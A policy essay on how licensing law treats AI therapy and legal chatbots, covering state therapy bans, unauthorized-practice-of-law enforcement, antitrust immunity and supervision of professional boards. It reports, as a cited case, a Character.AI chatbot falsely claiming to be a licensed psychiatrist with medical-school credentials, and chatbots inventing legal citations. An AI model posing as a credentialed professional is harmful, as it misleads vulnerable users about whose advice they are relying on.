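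The committee also reported that people were three times as likely to complete therapy sessions when they used Wysa's tools between sessions. That figure comes from an evaluation of a service for health workers, not a randomised trial. The committee relied on a blog post for the claim that chatbots produce about half as much improvement as ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy.

A better test appeared in 2025, when Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot, a chatbot the researchers had built and trained on examples of good therapy, and the rest waited. Over four weeks, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among the depressed users and anxiety symptoms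 by 31 percent among the anxious ones, much more than in the waiting group.

The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to beat because people who receive nothing don't even get the benefit of attention. The researchers also monitored the conversations, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user who expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The trial therefore can't show how well Therabot would do without human supervision or how well ChatGPT would do at the same task.

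The results still make a complete ban hard to justify on evidence alone. They would support a rule that lets a tested chatbot treat people with milder conditions while qualified staff monitor it for emergencies. Illinois does not allow this. The sponsors of California's bill included the name Therabot in their list of commercial "AI Therapists" without mentioning the trial.

### The fate of California's bill

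Senate Bill 903 became milder as it moved through the legislature. The version the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development (2026) considered in April closely followed Illinois's law and banned psychotherapy, including by AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla had announced early on that a state department would impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

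By July the bill instead banned anyone from advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. Providers could let AI draft diagnoses, screen patients or detect emotions only if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. A chatbot could hold therapeutic conversations if the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it for that use and it met federal privacy rules. The exception would have let a company use evidence to gain access to the market, though federal clearance is slow and had already proved too hard for Woebot.

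The July bill also gave licensing boards more power than Illinois does, by letting them write rules and ask courts for injunctions. In its *Bill Analysis* (2026), the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers and counsellors, supported the bill on the condition that legislators amend it. The board's enforcement staff had received only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year. Its three examples all concerned licensed therapists: one used AI for notes without the client's consent, one accidentally pasted a client's personal details into an AI tool, and one let AI guide a session. The board gave no example of a chatbot harming a client.

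Some of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' comments do not look like attempts to shut out rivals. The board suggested that legislators consider explicitly allowing apps that teach coping skills alongside treatment by a licensed professional. It also asked which board would be responsible for a chatbot that offered therapy without claiming a particular licence, since four boards regulate psychotherapists. The legislature did not answer that question in the July text, so a company might have had to negotiate with all four.

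The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate gave final approval 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. He thought the restrictions were too broad, for example in requiring professionals to directly approve routine screening decisions, according to the summary of his message in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). TechNet had called this requirement a "clinician bottleneck".

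If a clinic screens 500 people a month with a questionnaire and a therapist needs three minutes to approve each result, the approvals take 25 hours, enough time for 30 client sessions of 50 minutes. These reviews might be worthwhile if software often missed people in danger, but the bill's supporters offered no error rate for screening tools.

Newsom instead signed a more general bill, Assembly Bill 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic, it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement, and bars AI from independently performing tasks reserved for licence holders. The therapists got part of what they wanted, though their own bill failed. Another California law, Assembly Bill 489 of 2025, forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The licensing boards enforce it, and each use of a forbidden title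 counts as a separate violation.

### Pennsylvania's narrower target

California's 2025 law would have covered much of what Pennsylvania's investigator found on Character.AI. Besides falsely claiming to be licensed, the chatbot Emilie said it had attended medical school at Imperial College London, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State. Pennsylvania's suit rested mainly on the chatbot posing as a doctor.

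Tennessee's one-sentence law would probably cover Emilie too, since a psychiatrist is a mental health professional. If Character.AI had removed the title and credentials but left the rest of the conversation unchanged, that law would not apply, and Pennsylvania would have had to argue that talking about depression and medication was itself the practice of medicine. Under the Illinois model, the company might still be liable for offering therapy.

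The choice between the two kinds of law therefore depends on whether false credentials are the main danger. A frightened person may follow advice from a doctor that she would question from a program, and a ban on false claims protects her from being misled without taking away a tool she finds useful. It does not protect a user who knows he is talking to a program and gets terrible advice. In 2024 the American Psychological Association asked the Federal Trade Commission to act against chatbots that pose as therapists, and argued that the existing bans on false professional titles should apply to them. That request was much narrower than what therapists' associations later sought in California.

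### Antitrust law and free speech

Antitrust law can't be used to challenge any of these statutes, because a legislature's own acts are immune, and petitioning immunity protects the associations that lobbied for them. If California's psychologists had agreed to boycott clinics that used the five chatbots they named, they might have faced a suit for triple damages, but they could safely ask the legislature for a stricter result. A licensing board's actions under such a statute are not automatically immune. If Newsom had signed Senate Bill 903, a board controlled by practising therapists would still have needed active state supervision for immunity when it made a rule that went beyond the bill's text.

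A company could instead challenge a statute as a restriction on speech. In the most important recent case, *Chiles v. Salazar*, a human therapist challenged Colorado's ban on licensed counsellors trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, who uses only conversation, argued that the law censored her. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so the state needed little more than a reasonable purpose to justify it.

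On March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, eight to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint because it allowed counsellors to support a young client's identity but not to help the client change it. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed but thought a law restricting therapists' speech without favouring one viewpoint would raise a harder question. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought states could regulate treatment even when it consisted of words.

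The laws on AI therapy are closer to Kagan's harder question. Illinois's ban applies whether a chatbot encourages a user to leave her husband or stay with him, and the state would argue that it regulates who may provide a service. A company could reply that the ban restricts speech based on content, because it applies only to conversations on therapeutic subjects. The ruling for Vizaline, the map software company, would give that argument a little support, since the court refused to exempt licensing laws from free-speech review. But nobody in *Chiles* challenged the requirement that therapists hold a licence, and the Court did not consider software.

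It is also uncertain whether a chatbot's words count as anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was protected speech. A company that designed a program to give particular therapeutic advice would have a better claim to protection than a platform whose users invent the characters.

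If a court applied a stricter test, the evidence would matter in a way it does not under antitrust law. Illinois would have to show that AI therapy causes real harm and explain why a narrower law would not prevent it. The company could cite the Therabot trial, Tennessee's rule on advertising and the crisis protocols in the companion chatbot laws. The state could cite the 28 times Therabot's researchers had to step in. Laws against false credentials would be much easier to defend, because the First Amendment gives little protection to a company that misleads its customers about what they are buying.

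## Who decides whether an AI tool may give legal advice?

State legislatures wrote the laws against AI therapy, and California's governor vetoed one such bill. But in most states, the supreme court has the final say on who may practise law. The court leaves much of the daily regulation to lawyers, so a company that sells an AI legal tool may deal with a state bar for years before any judge looks at the product.

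Engstrom and Knowlton (2026) found in *Unauthorized Practice* that bar associations and courts did little to stop non-lawyers from practising law until after the Civil War. The American Bar Association (ABA) set up its committee on unauthorized practice only in 1932, when the Depression had left many lawyers short of work. One campaigner complained that "every year laymen are taking millions of dollars from the lawyers." The bar's campaign drove most non-lawyers out of the business and entrenched the doctrine that courts, not legislatures, regulate legal practice.

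### Courts, bars and prosecutors

Courts have defined legal practice broadly. In 1961 Arizona's supreme court included any acts "which lawyers customarily have carried on from day to day." Under that test, a program that drafts a lease is practising law, because lawyers draft leases. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Unauthorized Practice of Law (“UPL”) Issues* (2026) lists things a non-lawyer generally may not do for someone else, including giving legal advice, choosing or drafting legal documents, and interpreting how the law applies to that person's situation. A chatbot that reads an eviction notice and writes the tenant's reply probably does all of these.

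Several bodies may enforce the definition in the same state. Rhode and Ricca (2014), in *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, found that bar committees, supreme court commissions, attorneys general and local prosecutors shared the job. In Colorado, the Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel brings civil cases on behalf of the supreme court. The State Bar of California sends a cease-and-desist letter after an isolated violation and may go to court over repeated ones, according to its *Recent UPL Violations*. In New York, only prosecutors could enforce the rules at the time of Rhode and Ricca's study, and a lawyer for the state's bar association complained that these cases were "never going to be a high priority."

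Most states treat the unauthorized practice of law as both a crime and a civil wrong, according to *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for regulators from research centres at the University of Denver and Duke University. A company with an assurance from its state bar may therefore still risk prosecution by a district attorney.

### An immunity that dentists lack

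North Carolina's dental board needed active state supervision to be immune from antitrust law because practising dentists controlled it. A state supreme court needs no such supervision, as the failed challenge to Arizona's bar examination showed, so the Sherman Act would not apply to that court's rule that no chatbot may give legal advice.

A reasonable argument for treating the two differently is that supreme court justices don't sell legal services, so they lose nothing if a cheap program takes clients from lawyers. But they trained as lawyers, and many practised for years. They could share the profession's outlook in the way Kwak described among financial regulators, and antitrust law offers no remedy for that.

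The immunity covers the court's own decisions. A state bar is in much the same position as the dental board if it tells a company to stop based on its own reading of the court's definition, practising lawyers control that decision, and nobody reviews it. LegalZoom made that argument against North Carolina's bar in 2015. A bar that sues the company instead generally has petitioning immunity.

In practice, officials usually act by letter. Of the officials who answered Rhode and Ricca's question about outcomes, 45 percent said that most or almost all of their cases ended informally, typically with a warning or a cease-and-desist letter. The court whose authority backs the letters never sees those cases.

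### Who complains about unlicensed advice

In the summer of 2013, Rhode and Ricca questioned the people who enforce these rules and got answers from 47 bodies in 42 states and the District of Columbia, although not every body answered every question. Of the 31 that could estimate where their complaints came from, 74 percent received no more than half from clients or consumers, and 42 percent received more than half from lawyers.

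Sixty-nine percent of respondents could not recall a case of serious injury in the previous year. Almost all the others described immigration fraud, typically cases in which someone paid a large sum for help and got none. New Hampshire's consumer protection chief knew of no case in which unauthorized practice had caused harm, but knew of some in which it had helped. Yet 84 percent of respondents thought unauthorized practice threatened the public, and 78 percent thought it threatened lawyers.

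Rhode and Ricca also read 103 court decisions from the previous ten years. In only a quarter of them, the court analysed whether the conduct had caused or could cause harm, and in 11 percent it considered whether the service met a public need.

The complaint figures are weaker evidence of self-interest than they look. Lawyers and judges are the most likely to notice a botched filing, while the client may never learn that a form was wrong. Immigrants without legal status often avoid the authorities. The small number of complaints from clients therefore doesn't prove that few clients were harmed. The survey also depended on officials' memories. The court decisions are harder to explain this way, because a judge can ask for evidence of harm. Ohio's supreme court has said it needs none, since the rules exist to prevent harm before it happens. That makes sense for a service already shown to be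 risky, but it would also justify banning a harmless one.

Customers' injuries mattered more in 2013 than in 1979. In 1979, only 2 percent of the 1,188 investigations, inquiries and complaints that bar officials reported came from customers and involved a specific injury. The 2013 survey used a different measure, but 71 percent of its respondents received at least a quarter of their complaints from customers.

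Newer figures are scarce. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2025) reports that the state bar received 33 requests to investigate unauthorized practice in 2024 and took formal action in five matters. Half of the complaints came from lawyers. In 2025 the bar received 22 requests and took formal action in eight matters, and more than 40 percent of complaints came from judges and lawyers (Oklahoma Bar Journal, 2026). Figures from one state can't establish a national trend, but the share of complaints from the profession resembles what Rhode and Ricca found.

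Enforcement actions are so rare that an AI company may be unlikely to face one in a given year. But an investor who can't tell whether a product is legal may still decline to fund it. Bednarz and colleagues call this the intimidation effect of the rules, and the people it affects don't appear in enforcement statistics.

### Disputes over AI and unlicensed advisers

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case in 2024 because the product did not live up to the company's claim that it could replace a human lawyer's expertise. According to Bednarz and colleagues, a 2025 order required DoNotPay to stop making deceptive claims, pay $193,000 and notify its customers. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the case but, in a separate statement, opposed using it to enforce a lawyers' monopoly. The case concerned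 what the company had told customers, so the FTC didn't need to decide whether software may practise law. If DoNotPay had given the same answers but advertised honestly, the case would have had no basis, though a state bar might still have objected.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* raises the question that the FTC avoided. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026. Bednarz and colleagues describe the case as the first suit for unauthorized practice of law against a general-purpose AI tool. The complaint, quoted in Berman's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*, alleges that ChatGPT practises law "by providing users with legal analysis, legal advice, legal research" and drafted documents. Unauthorized practice is one of the suit's three claims.

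The plaintiff is an insurance company seeking damages, not a regulator. If a court allowed private parties to recover damages whenever a chatbot analysed someone's legal position, persuading the state bar to leave AI tools alone would not protect their makers from private lawsuits. A ruling that the user practises law on her own behalf when she types a question would remove much of the threat.

So far, free speech has been a weaker defence for unlicensed legal advice than it was for Vizaline's maps. Upsolve, a nonprofit with a free online tool for filing bankruptcy, wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to advise New Yorkers facing debt-collection suits. In some places more than 90 percent of such suits end in default judgment, usually because the person sued never responds. Upsolve sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, in 2022 and won an early injunction. An appeals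 court vacated it in 2025 and sent the case back for review under a test that is easier for the state to meet.

In March 2026 Judge Kaplan ruled for New York. According to Getman (2026), who supports the ruling, Kaplan found that the restrictions advanced important government interests without unduly burdening speech. The Supreme Court decided *Chiles* later that month, so a court that reconsiders the question will have to consider it. *Chiles* may not help Upsolve much, because New York's rule applies whichever side of a debt dispute the adviser takes. Kaplan's case also concerned people, who can go to law school and pass the bar exam, while a program can't get a licence however accurate it is.

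### Invented cases and wrong answers

One argument for restricting legal chatbots is that their use has already caused problems in court. *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), a paper from a group that includes the National Center for State Courts, reports that many people who use AI to represent themselves submit filings that contain invented material. A Colorado appeals court did not punish a man who had filed such a brief, but it refused to let him replace it and warned that it might punish others who did the same. Another court made a litigant state in every future filing that he had checked his citations.

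An invented case wastes the time of the judge and the opponent, who have to look for it. It can hurt the user more, because she may have relied on it to turn down a settlement. She also has less protection than a lawyer's client, who can complain to the bar and sue for malpractice. A bar that ignored these harms would fail at the main purpose of the rules.

Accuracy also depends on information that the rules discourage a program from using. Bednarz and colleagues report that a family law chatbot with no access to the facts of a user's case was right only 60 percent of the time, too unreliable to deploy. Los Angeles's main trial court had more success with a tool for traffic tickets, whose use more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up the user's ticket and list her options. But Colorado's list reserves applying the law to one person's facts for lawyers. A company that wants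 to avoid trouble with the bar has a reason to keep its answers general, which can make them less useful and sometimes less accurate.

Most people who use AI legal tools can't get a lawyer instead. Even a fairly inexperienced lawyer charges about $300 an hour, according to Engstrom and Knowlton, and at least one side has no lawyer in roughly three-quarters of civil cases in state courts. Legal aid organisations turn away half of the eligible people who ask for help. Engstrom and Knowlton reviewed nearly a century of research and concluded that specially trained non-lawyers can give competent legal help, and did better than lawyers in some studies. Critics fear that poorer clients will get inferior service while richer ones keep their lawyers.

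That research concerned people trained in a narrow field, such as disability benefits or bankruptcy. It gives some support to a program built for one kind of case, tested on such cases and overseen by someone who knows them. It is much less relevant to a general chatbot that answers every question with the same confidence. NCSC's paper concedes that few legal AI tools have been rigorously studied, and Bednarz and colleagues, who also favour more access, describe the evidence on users' outcomes as limited.

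### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

In September 2025 Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel announced that it would ordinarily not pursue makers of AI legal tools who met certain conditions. ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* quotes Jessica Yates, the office's head, as saying that the group behind the policy had first discussed changing the definition of legal practice. The policy let the office act without changing that definition. It runs for an initial three years, which gives the state time to see whether it helps consumers.

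Lawyers must supervise the developers, and the tool must make clear that it isn't a lawyer. The policy also addresses privacy, users' informed consent and limits on what the tool may do. Yates said it is meant to help people without a lawyer who are trying to resolve a dispute with, for example, a landlord or an insurance company. Developers don't have to apply, and anyone whose tool meets the conditions may rely on the policy.

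The cost of supervision per user depends on how many users a tool has. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends 15 hours a month on a tool, the bill is $4,500, or 50 cents each for 9,000 users and $30 each for 150. Requiring supervision will therefore burden small developers most, including some that serve people with rare legal problems. It also gives lawyers paid work, as a sign-off rule does, although a lawyer who supervises the developer doesn't have to read each answer.

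The policy does not change the underlying law. In its September 2026 guide, the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel still warned that companies offering these services "could be engaged in the unauthorized practice of law", and listed harm to consumers among the factors it considers before prosecuting. If a Denver company meets every condition and sells a program that helps tenants answer eviction suits, the office will probably not prosecute it. But a landlord could still bring a suit like Nippon Life's, a tenant could sue over bad advice, and the bar of any other state where the company has customers could tell it to stop. Yates's successor could also withdraw the policy without a vote of the legislature.

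Bednarz and colleagues based their toolkit partly on Colorado's example, and more than 250 people contributed to the project. Jessica Bednarz served on the subcommittee that developed the Colorado policy, so she is assessing work she helped to produce, but the toolkit openly discusses the weaknesses of such policies. It describes them as a temporary bridge to changes in the rules and acknowledges that they benefit technology companies and investors as well as consumers. It also recommends treating programs designed for legal work, with limited scope and a way to hand difficult cases to a person, more leniently than general chatbots. That distinction is sensible, but OpenAI's millions of users would probably be asking their legal questions of a general chatbot.

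Utah's sandbox required Doctronic to report its results to the state, but Colorado's policy imposes no comparable duty. Bednarz and colleagues note that regulators who choose this approach must rely on voluntary data, independent research and complaints. Complaints were a poor guide to harm in 2013. Unless someone collects better data, Colorado could end the three years knowing how many tools had appeared but little about whether their users won or lost.

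### Changing the rules themselves

NCSC's paper sets out three options that a state could combine. The state could permit AI tools that pass some form of vetting, with requirements on disclosure and data security. It could test them in a sandbox, as Utah has done with medical tools. Or it could narrow the definition of unauthorized practice so that only people who pass themselves off as lawyers break the law.

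The last option would turn a licence into something close to a rule about who may use the title of lawyer, at least outside the courtroom. DoNotPay's slogan would still be a problem, but a company that described its product honestly could let it draft a will or advise a tenant. Users who received bad advice would have to rely on consumer protection law and private lawsuits, which usually help only after the damage is done, so the option suits a simple contract better than a custody dispute.

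More than 25 years ago, Texas exempted computer software from its ban on the unauthorized practice of law, as long as the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer. The state's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee had sued Parsons Technology, which sold a program with legal forms and instructions, and a federal judge had ruled that the program violated the law. The legislature passed the exemption while the company was appealing. Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer who has chaired the ABA's Center for Professional Responsibility, told the ABA Journal that other states could pass a similar exemption for AI. This would give developers much more certainty than Colorado's policy does. But the Texas exemption requires only a disclaimer, so a dangerous program could also qualify.

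Other legislatures may not have the same freedom. Colorado's supreme court claims exclusive authority over the practice of law, although it has accepted some statutes that let non-lawyers represent people, for instance in disputes over unemployment benefits. The Texas legislature overrode the Texas Medical Board in Teladoc's favor, but in a state whose supreme court guards its authority closely, a company with a legal chatbot might have to persuade the court instead.

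On September 16, 2025, Tennessee's supreme court asked for public comments on how to change its regulation of lawyers so that people could find affordable legal help. It acknowledged that its own admission requirements limit the supply of legal services and raise their cost. Two of its seven questions concerned the ABA's role in deciding which law schools' graduates may take the bar examination.

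A reply from FTC and Justice Department officials, *Potential Regulatory Reforms to Increase Access to Quality Legal Representation* (April 30, 2026), argues that relying on the ABA's accreditation gives state power to people with a financial interest in how it is used. Practising lawyers dominate the association and gain if fewer competitors qualify, while law school staff dominate the council that accredits schools and gain from expensive requirements. The officials object to compulsory physical libraries, strict limits on online courses, and a minimum number of credits that in practice means three years of study. The council says its accreditation work is independent of the rest of the ABA.

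The officials urged Tennessee to let its examiners approve unaccredited schools in other states and to encourage rival accreditors. The supreme courts of Texas and Florida had already ended the ABA's role as sole gatekeeper in January 2026, though both still accept graduates of ABA-accredited schools. These changes could eventually produce more lawyers and lower legal fees, but new students would need years to qualify.

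The officials didn't address AI tools or unauthorized practice. A similar conflict of interest arises there whenever a committee of practising lawyers decides what a program may tell a tenant about her lease. Tennessee's court could consider that conflict in the same inquiry because it has authority over both subjects.

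## Which existing institutions keep competitors away from the decision, and how have they done?

After the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board in 2015, a state that wanted its boards to stay immune from antitrust law had two main options. It could take seats away from practitioners, or it could keep them and let an official from outside the profession overrule the board. Several states chose the second. England and Wales had already separated the regulation of lawyers from the body that represents them. Utah's supreme court tried a monitored exception to its own rules. The European Union requires governments to justify new professional rules before adopting them.

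### Practitioners kept their seats

Practitioners' control of dental boards has not shrunk since the ruling, as Slivinski found, and Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* (February 2025) gives the details. The foundation is a law firm that sues governments over licensing rules and has sued the Texas dental board, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its seat counts come from state laws that anyone can check. Practitioners hold 85 percent of dental board seats on average and at least two-thirds in every state. The boards in Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee and Wyoming have no public members. Georgia added six practitioner seats after the ruling. Texas cut four of its board's 15 seats, three of them public, which raised the practitioners' share from 67 to 82 percent.

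The foundation goes too far in concluding that almost every dental board now violates the Court's standards, because a board full of practitioners is lawful and the study did not examine who reviews the boards' decisions. Practitioners fill every seat on Mississippi's dental board, 94 percent in Georgia and 92 percent in Ohio, but after 2015 each of these states created a reviewer who can overrule the board.

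Polk (2025), who co-wrote the study, makes a better criticism in *A decade later, state licensing boards still rig the system*, arguing that most states have done little more than name an official to rubber-stamp whatever the boards decide. Seat counts can't settle whether this is true, because it depends on which decisions reach the official, what the official asks about them and how often the official rejects them.

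### Which decisions reach the reviewer

If a state medical board decided that a symptom-checking program was practising medicine and wrote to tell its maker to stop, no reviewer in Texas would see the letter. The state's Regulatory Compliance Division, set up in the governor's office in November 2019, reviews only proposed rules that affect competition. In Mississippi, the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general sit as a commission that also reviews only regulations, including existing ones, according to the statute on FindLaw.

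A review limited to rules misses restrictions that a board imposes through guidance, as happened in Texas. In spring 2020, a few months after the division opened, the state's dental board announced in its pandemic guidance that dentists were not authorised to practise dentistry remotely, although no statute or rule prohibited it. The board read its rule about recording the findings of hands-on examinations as requiring such an examination at every visit. Because it had not proposed a new rule, it had nothing to submit for review. Pacific Legal Foundation sued, and the legislature then stopped the board from banning remote dentistry.

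Georgia's review covers more. The governor must approve or veto every board rule in writing, and anyone who objects to another board action can appeal to the governor, who may change or reverse it. FindLaw's text of the statute gives the governor 90 days. The Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget provides a form for these challenges, so the maker of the symptom checker could have someone other than a doctor review the letter without filing a lawsuit.

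Ohio gives the maker the strongest position. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Actions reviewed by common sense initiative office*, a person affected by a board's action has 30 days to refer it to the Common Sense Initiative Office, which is part of the governor's office. The board must then suspend the action until the office approves it. If the office disapproves, the action is void. But the section sets no deadline for the office, so a program that misses heart attacks could stay on sale during the review. The section also protects boards by requiring private parties to go through the review before they bring an antitrust suit. If the board asks, a court must pause any private suit over an action that the office has not yet reviewed.

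These reviews mostly exclude discipline of individual licensees. Mississippi leaves it out, and so does Ohio unless someone sues and the board has the suit paused. A doctor who lost her licence for letting a program write prescriptions would therefore find it hard to get a review, and so would the program's maker. Oklahoma's governor tried to close this gap in July 2015. According to the National Law Review (2015), practitioner-controlled boards had to send licensing decisions and other actions short of rule-making to the attorney general for a written analysis, and had to follow it.

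These systems usually don't cover lawyers. Georgia's statute expressly excludes the state bar (Justia, *2016 Georgia Code*, 2016), and Mississippi's covers only executive-branch boards, so a company with a legal chatbot could not use either.

### What the reviewer asks

A Texas board that submits a rule to the Regulatory Compliance Division must explain what harm the rule is meant to address, why a less restrictive measure would not be enough, how many licensees it affects and whether it will raise prices or make services harder to get. *An Update on Active Supervision and the Regulatory Compliance Division*, a set of slides by the division's director, Bennett, lists these requirements. The division may consider only public knowledge, testimony at a public hearing and written material from people who identify themselves, so a professional association can't make its case in a private telephone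 call. The division must also publish what it used.

The division decides only whether the rule's effect on competition is consistent with state policy as the legislature wrote it, which is a narrower question than the one it asks the board. If a medical board proposed to ban diagnostic software, the division could approve the ban without assessing how often the software is wrong, because the practice act already reserves diagnosis for physicians. That review may be enough for antitrust immunity, but it does little for patients who would have been better off with the software.

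Ohio also requires the office, if it finds that state policy supports the board, to ask whether that policy is only a pretext for conduct that would break antitrust law if private firms did it. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Procedure for Actions or Proposed Actions* calls for boards to give their health and safety reasons and any supporting evidence, and lets the office hold hearings, study the market, commission research and consult experts. The pretext test would have suited North Carolina's teeth-whitening dispute well, since the dentists had a plausible statute and a file of complaints about low prices.

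Connecticut went furthest in its written rules. The Connecticut General Assembly's *PA 16-185* (2016) turned adverse decisions by boards under the Department of Consumer Protection into proposals. The commissioner now makes the final decision and must reject any proposal that will have an anticompetitive effect. Taken literally, this would catch almost every refusal of a licence, because each one keeps out a competitor, so the commissioner presumably reads the requirement more loosely. The commissioner can also drop a complaint about unlicensed work without the board's consent. This second power matters more for a small company, since many disputes are effectively over once an investigation starts.

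These boards regulate architects, engineers, electricians and estate agents, among others. A 2015 law covers sixteen health boards and gives the public health commissioner fifteen days after a complaint to decide whether to take over a board's decision. The National Law Review pointed out that the commissioner at the time was a doctor. Under the FTC staff's definition, a commissioner licensed by the state's medical board could not count as an independent supervisor of that board's decisions.

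Georgia's statute requires only a written approval or veto and doesn't mention reasons. The governor had certified the dental rule that SmileDirectClub challenged, but the board members still could not get the case dismissed. Montana's system looks weaker. The National Association of Attorneys General reported, in a review of the first two years after the ruling, that Montana law presumes approval if the labour commissioner issues no written decision within 30 days, unless someone shows otherwise. The title insurers lost their immunity in 1992 over fees that took effect in much the same way.

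### How often the answer is no

Texas has the best data. In its first two years the division reviewed 95 rules and rejected nine. It told boards exactly how to fix three of the nine and sent the other six back with general instructions. According to Bennett, a review took 59 days on average, against a legal limit of 90. The rejection rate is low, but the division did not simply approve everything boards submitted. The rate may also understate the division's effect, since a board that expects questions about alternatives may soften a rule before submitting it, and the count doesn't include rules that boards never proposed.

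The division also let the dental board require clinical examinations on live patients or hands-on simulations, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Notification of Recently Issued Determination Letter*. Such an examination raises the cost of becoming a dentist, but it also seems a sensible requirement for someone who will drill teeth.

The division seems to have become less busy. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Determination Letters* lists about fifty letters. About two-fifths concern the Department of Motor Vehicles, and only two come from reviews numbered in 2023. The Texas Medical Board must also submit rules, and its dispute with Teladoc did much to show why Texas needed a reviewer, but the list has no letter about it. One innocent explanation is that the legislature had already taken away the board's power to require face-to-face visits. Another is that boards first decide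 for themselves which of their rules affect competition, though the division can call in a rule it suspects of doing so.

Mississippi's record is harder to judge. Watson (2022), in *Tackle the Tape*, lists 62 rules that the commission took up in 2020 and 2021. Michael Watson, the secretary of state and one of the commission's three members, voted against four and abstained on two. The document is his office's application for an award, and it records his votes but not the commission's decisions. It credits him with helping to reduce 57 regulations, for example by cutting more than 100 classroom hours from massage therapists' training. At one meeting in June 2021 the commission considered 20 rules, twelve of them from the medical board, and Watson voted for them all. The commission did not start requiring boards to send an assessment of each rule's impact until that meeting. Three elected officials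 with other jobs can't have studied 20 rules closely themselves, so the quality of the review depends on their staff.

Comparable totals don't seem to exist for Georgia, Ohio or Connecticut. Someone could compile Ohio's, because its office must post a memorandum explaining each decision.

States are under less pressure to supervise licensing boards well than the 2015 ruling suggested. Several of the first antitrust suits against boards ended in the boards' favour, sometimes because the Constitution limits suits against states rather than because anyone had supervised the board. Slivinski thinks such cases are hard to pursue unless the plaintiff is a government body. As a result, a reviewer who approves everything may go unchallenged for years.

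### North Carolina after its own case

North Carolina, which lost in the Supreme Court, has changed its law less than Texas or Ohio. *Review of North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (Saunders, 2024) summarises the proposals for legislators that a legislative subcommittee drew up in 2016. Board members would have had antitrust training every two years. Boards would have used standard wording in letters to unlicensed people, and could have ordered someone to stop only through a court or with specific statutory authority. These changes suited the problem of the dentists' letters well. But the summary mentions no official with a veto, so the proposals alone would probably not have made the boards immune from antitrust suits.

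The House passed one of the resulting bills, but it died in the Senate's finance committee without a hearing. Two others never got a hearing. In 2017 the House added the dental board provisions to a fourth bill, and the Senate refused to agree.

North Carolina has a Rules Review Commission, which predates the case. In 2025 the dental board proposed that every dental office appoint one dentist to supervise the others, a rule that the board admitted no other state had. The commission unanimously rejected it as an attempt to change the "landscape of dentistry", according to *The NC Dental Board is ripe for reform* (Petersen, 2026), an opinion piece by a retired dentist and lawyer. Petersen thinks the rule would have burdened large practices that compete with small ones, and he says internal messages showed the board had chosen rule-making to avoid a debate in the legislature.

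The rejection shows that a reviewer with a veto can stop a practitioner-run board. However, the commission mainly checks whether a board has authority for a rule and has followed the procedure, and state law bars it from considering the rule's quality or efficacy. A rule against AI that was clearly within the board's authority might therefore pass however weak the evidence for it. The North Carolina Bar Association's *Recent Guidance On the ‘State Supervision’ Requirement* says the commission had all the hallmarks of an active supervisor but might still not satisfy the FTC.

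The dental board also brought another case over teeth whitening, and a hygienist sued it over that case in 2025. By Petersen's account, the board set aside about $750,000 for its defence before settling. The commission could not have prevented the dispute, because it reviews rules, not cases against individuals.

### Lawyers in England and Wales

For a long time the Law Society both represented and regulated solicitors, who do most of the legal work for the public in England and Wales. The Legal Services Act 2007 required it to separate the two jobs. The Law Society still lobbies for solicitors, while the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) writes their rules, authorises firms and investigates complaints. The Legal Services Board oversees the SRA and the regulators of other lawyers, and must approve changes to their rules. Solicitors' fees pay for this system, but solicitors don't control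 it. The Legal Services Board's chair and most of its members must be people who have never been lawyers, and the SRA's own board also has a lay majority.

The Act reserves only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, speaking for someone in the higher courts and preparing certain property documents, and ordinary legal advice is not one of them. Any person or program may explain a lease to a tenant, subject to the general law on misleading and careless advice. The question that led Colorado to promise not to prosecute some AI developers therefore hardly arises.

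The Lord Chancellor can add to the list of reserved activities on the Legal Services Board's recommendation. In 2013 the Board recommended adding will-writing. Researchers had earlier collected wills from ordinary customers and had experts assess them. About a quarter failed, and the solicitors' wills were roughly as bad as those of unregulated will-writers. The Lord Chancellor refused because he thought the Board had not shown that milder measures would fail, and his refusal left customers with bad wills from both groups. American bars have rarely had to face evidence like this, which compares outsiders with the profession rather than with a perfect standard.

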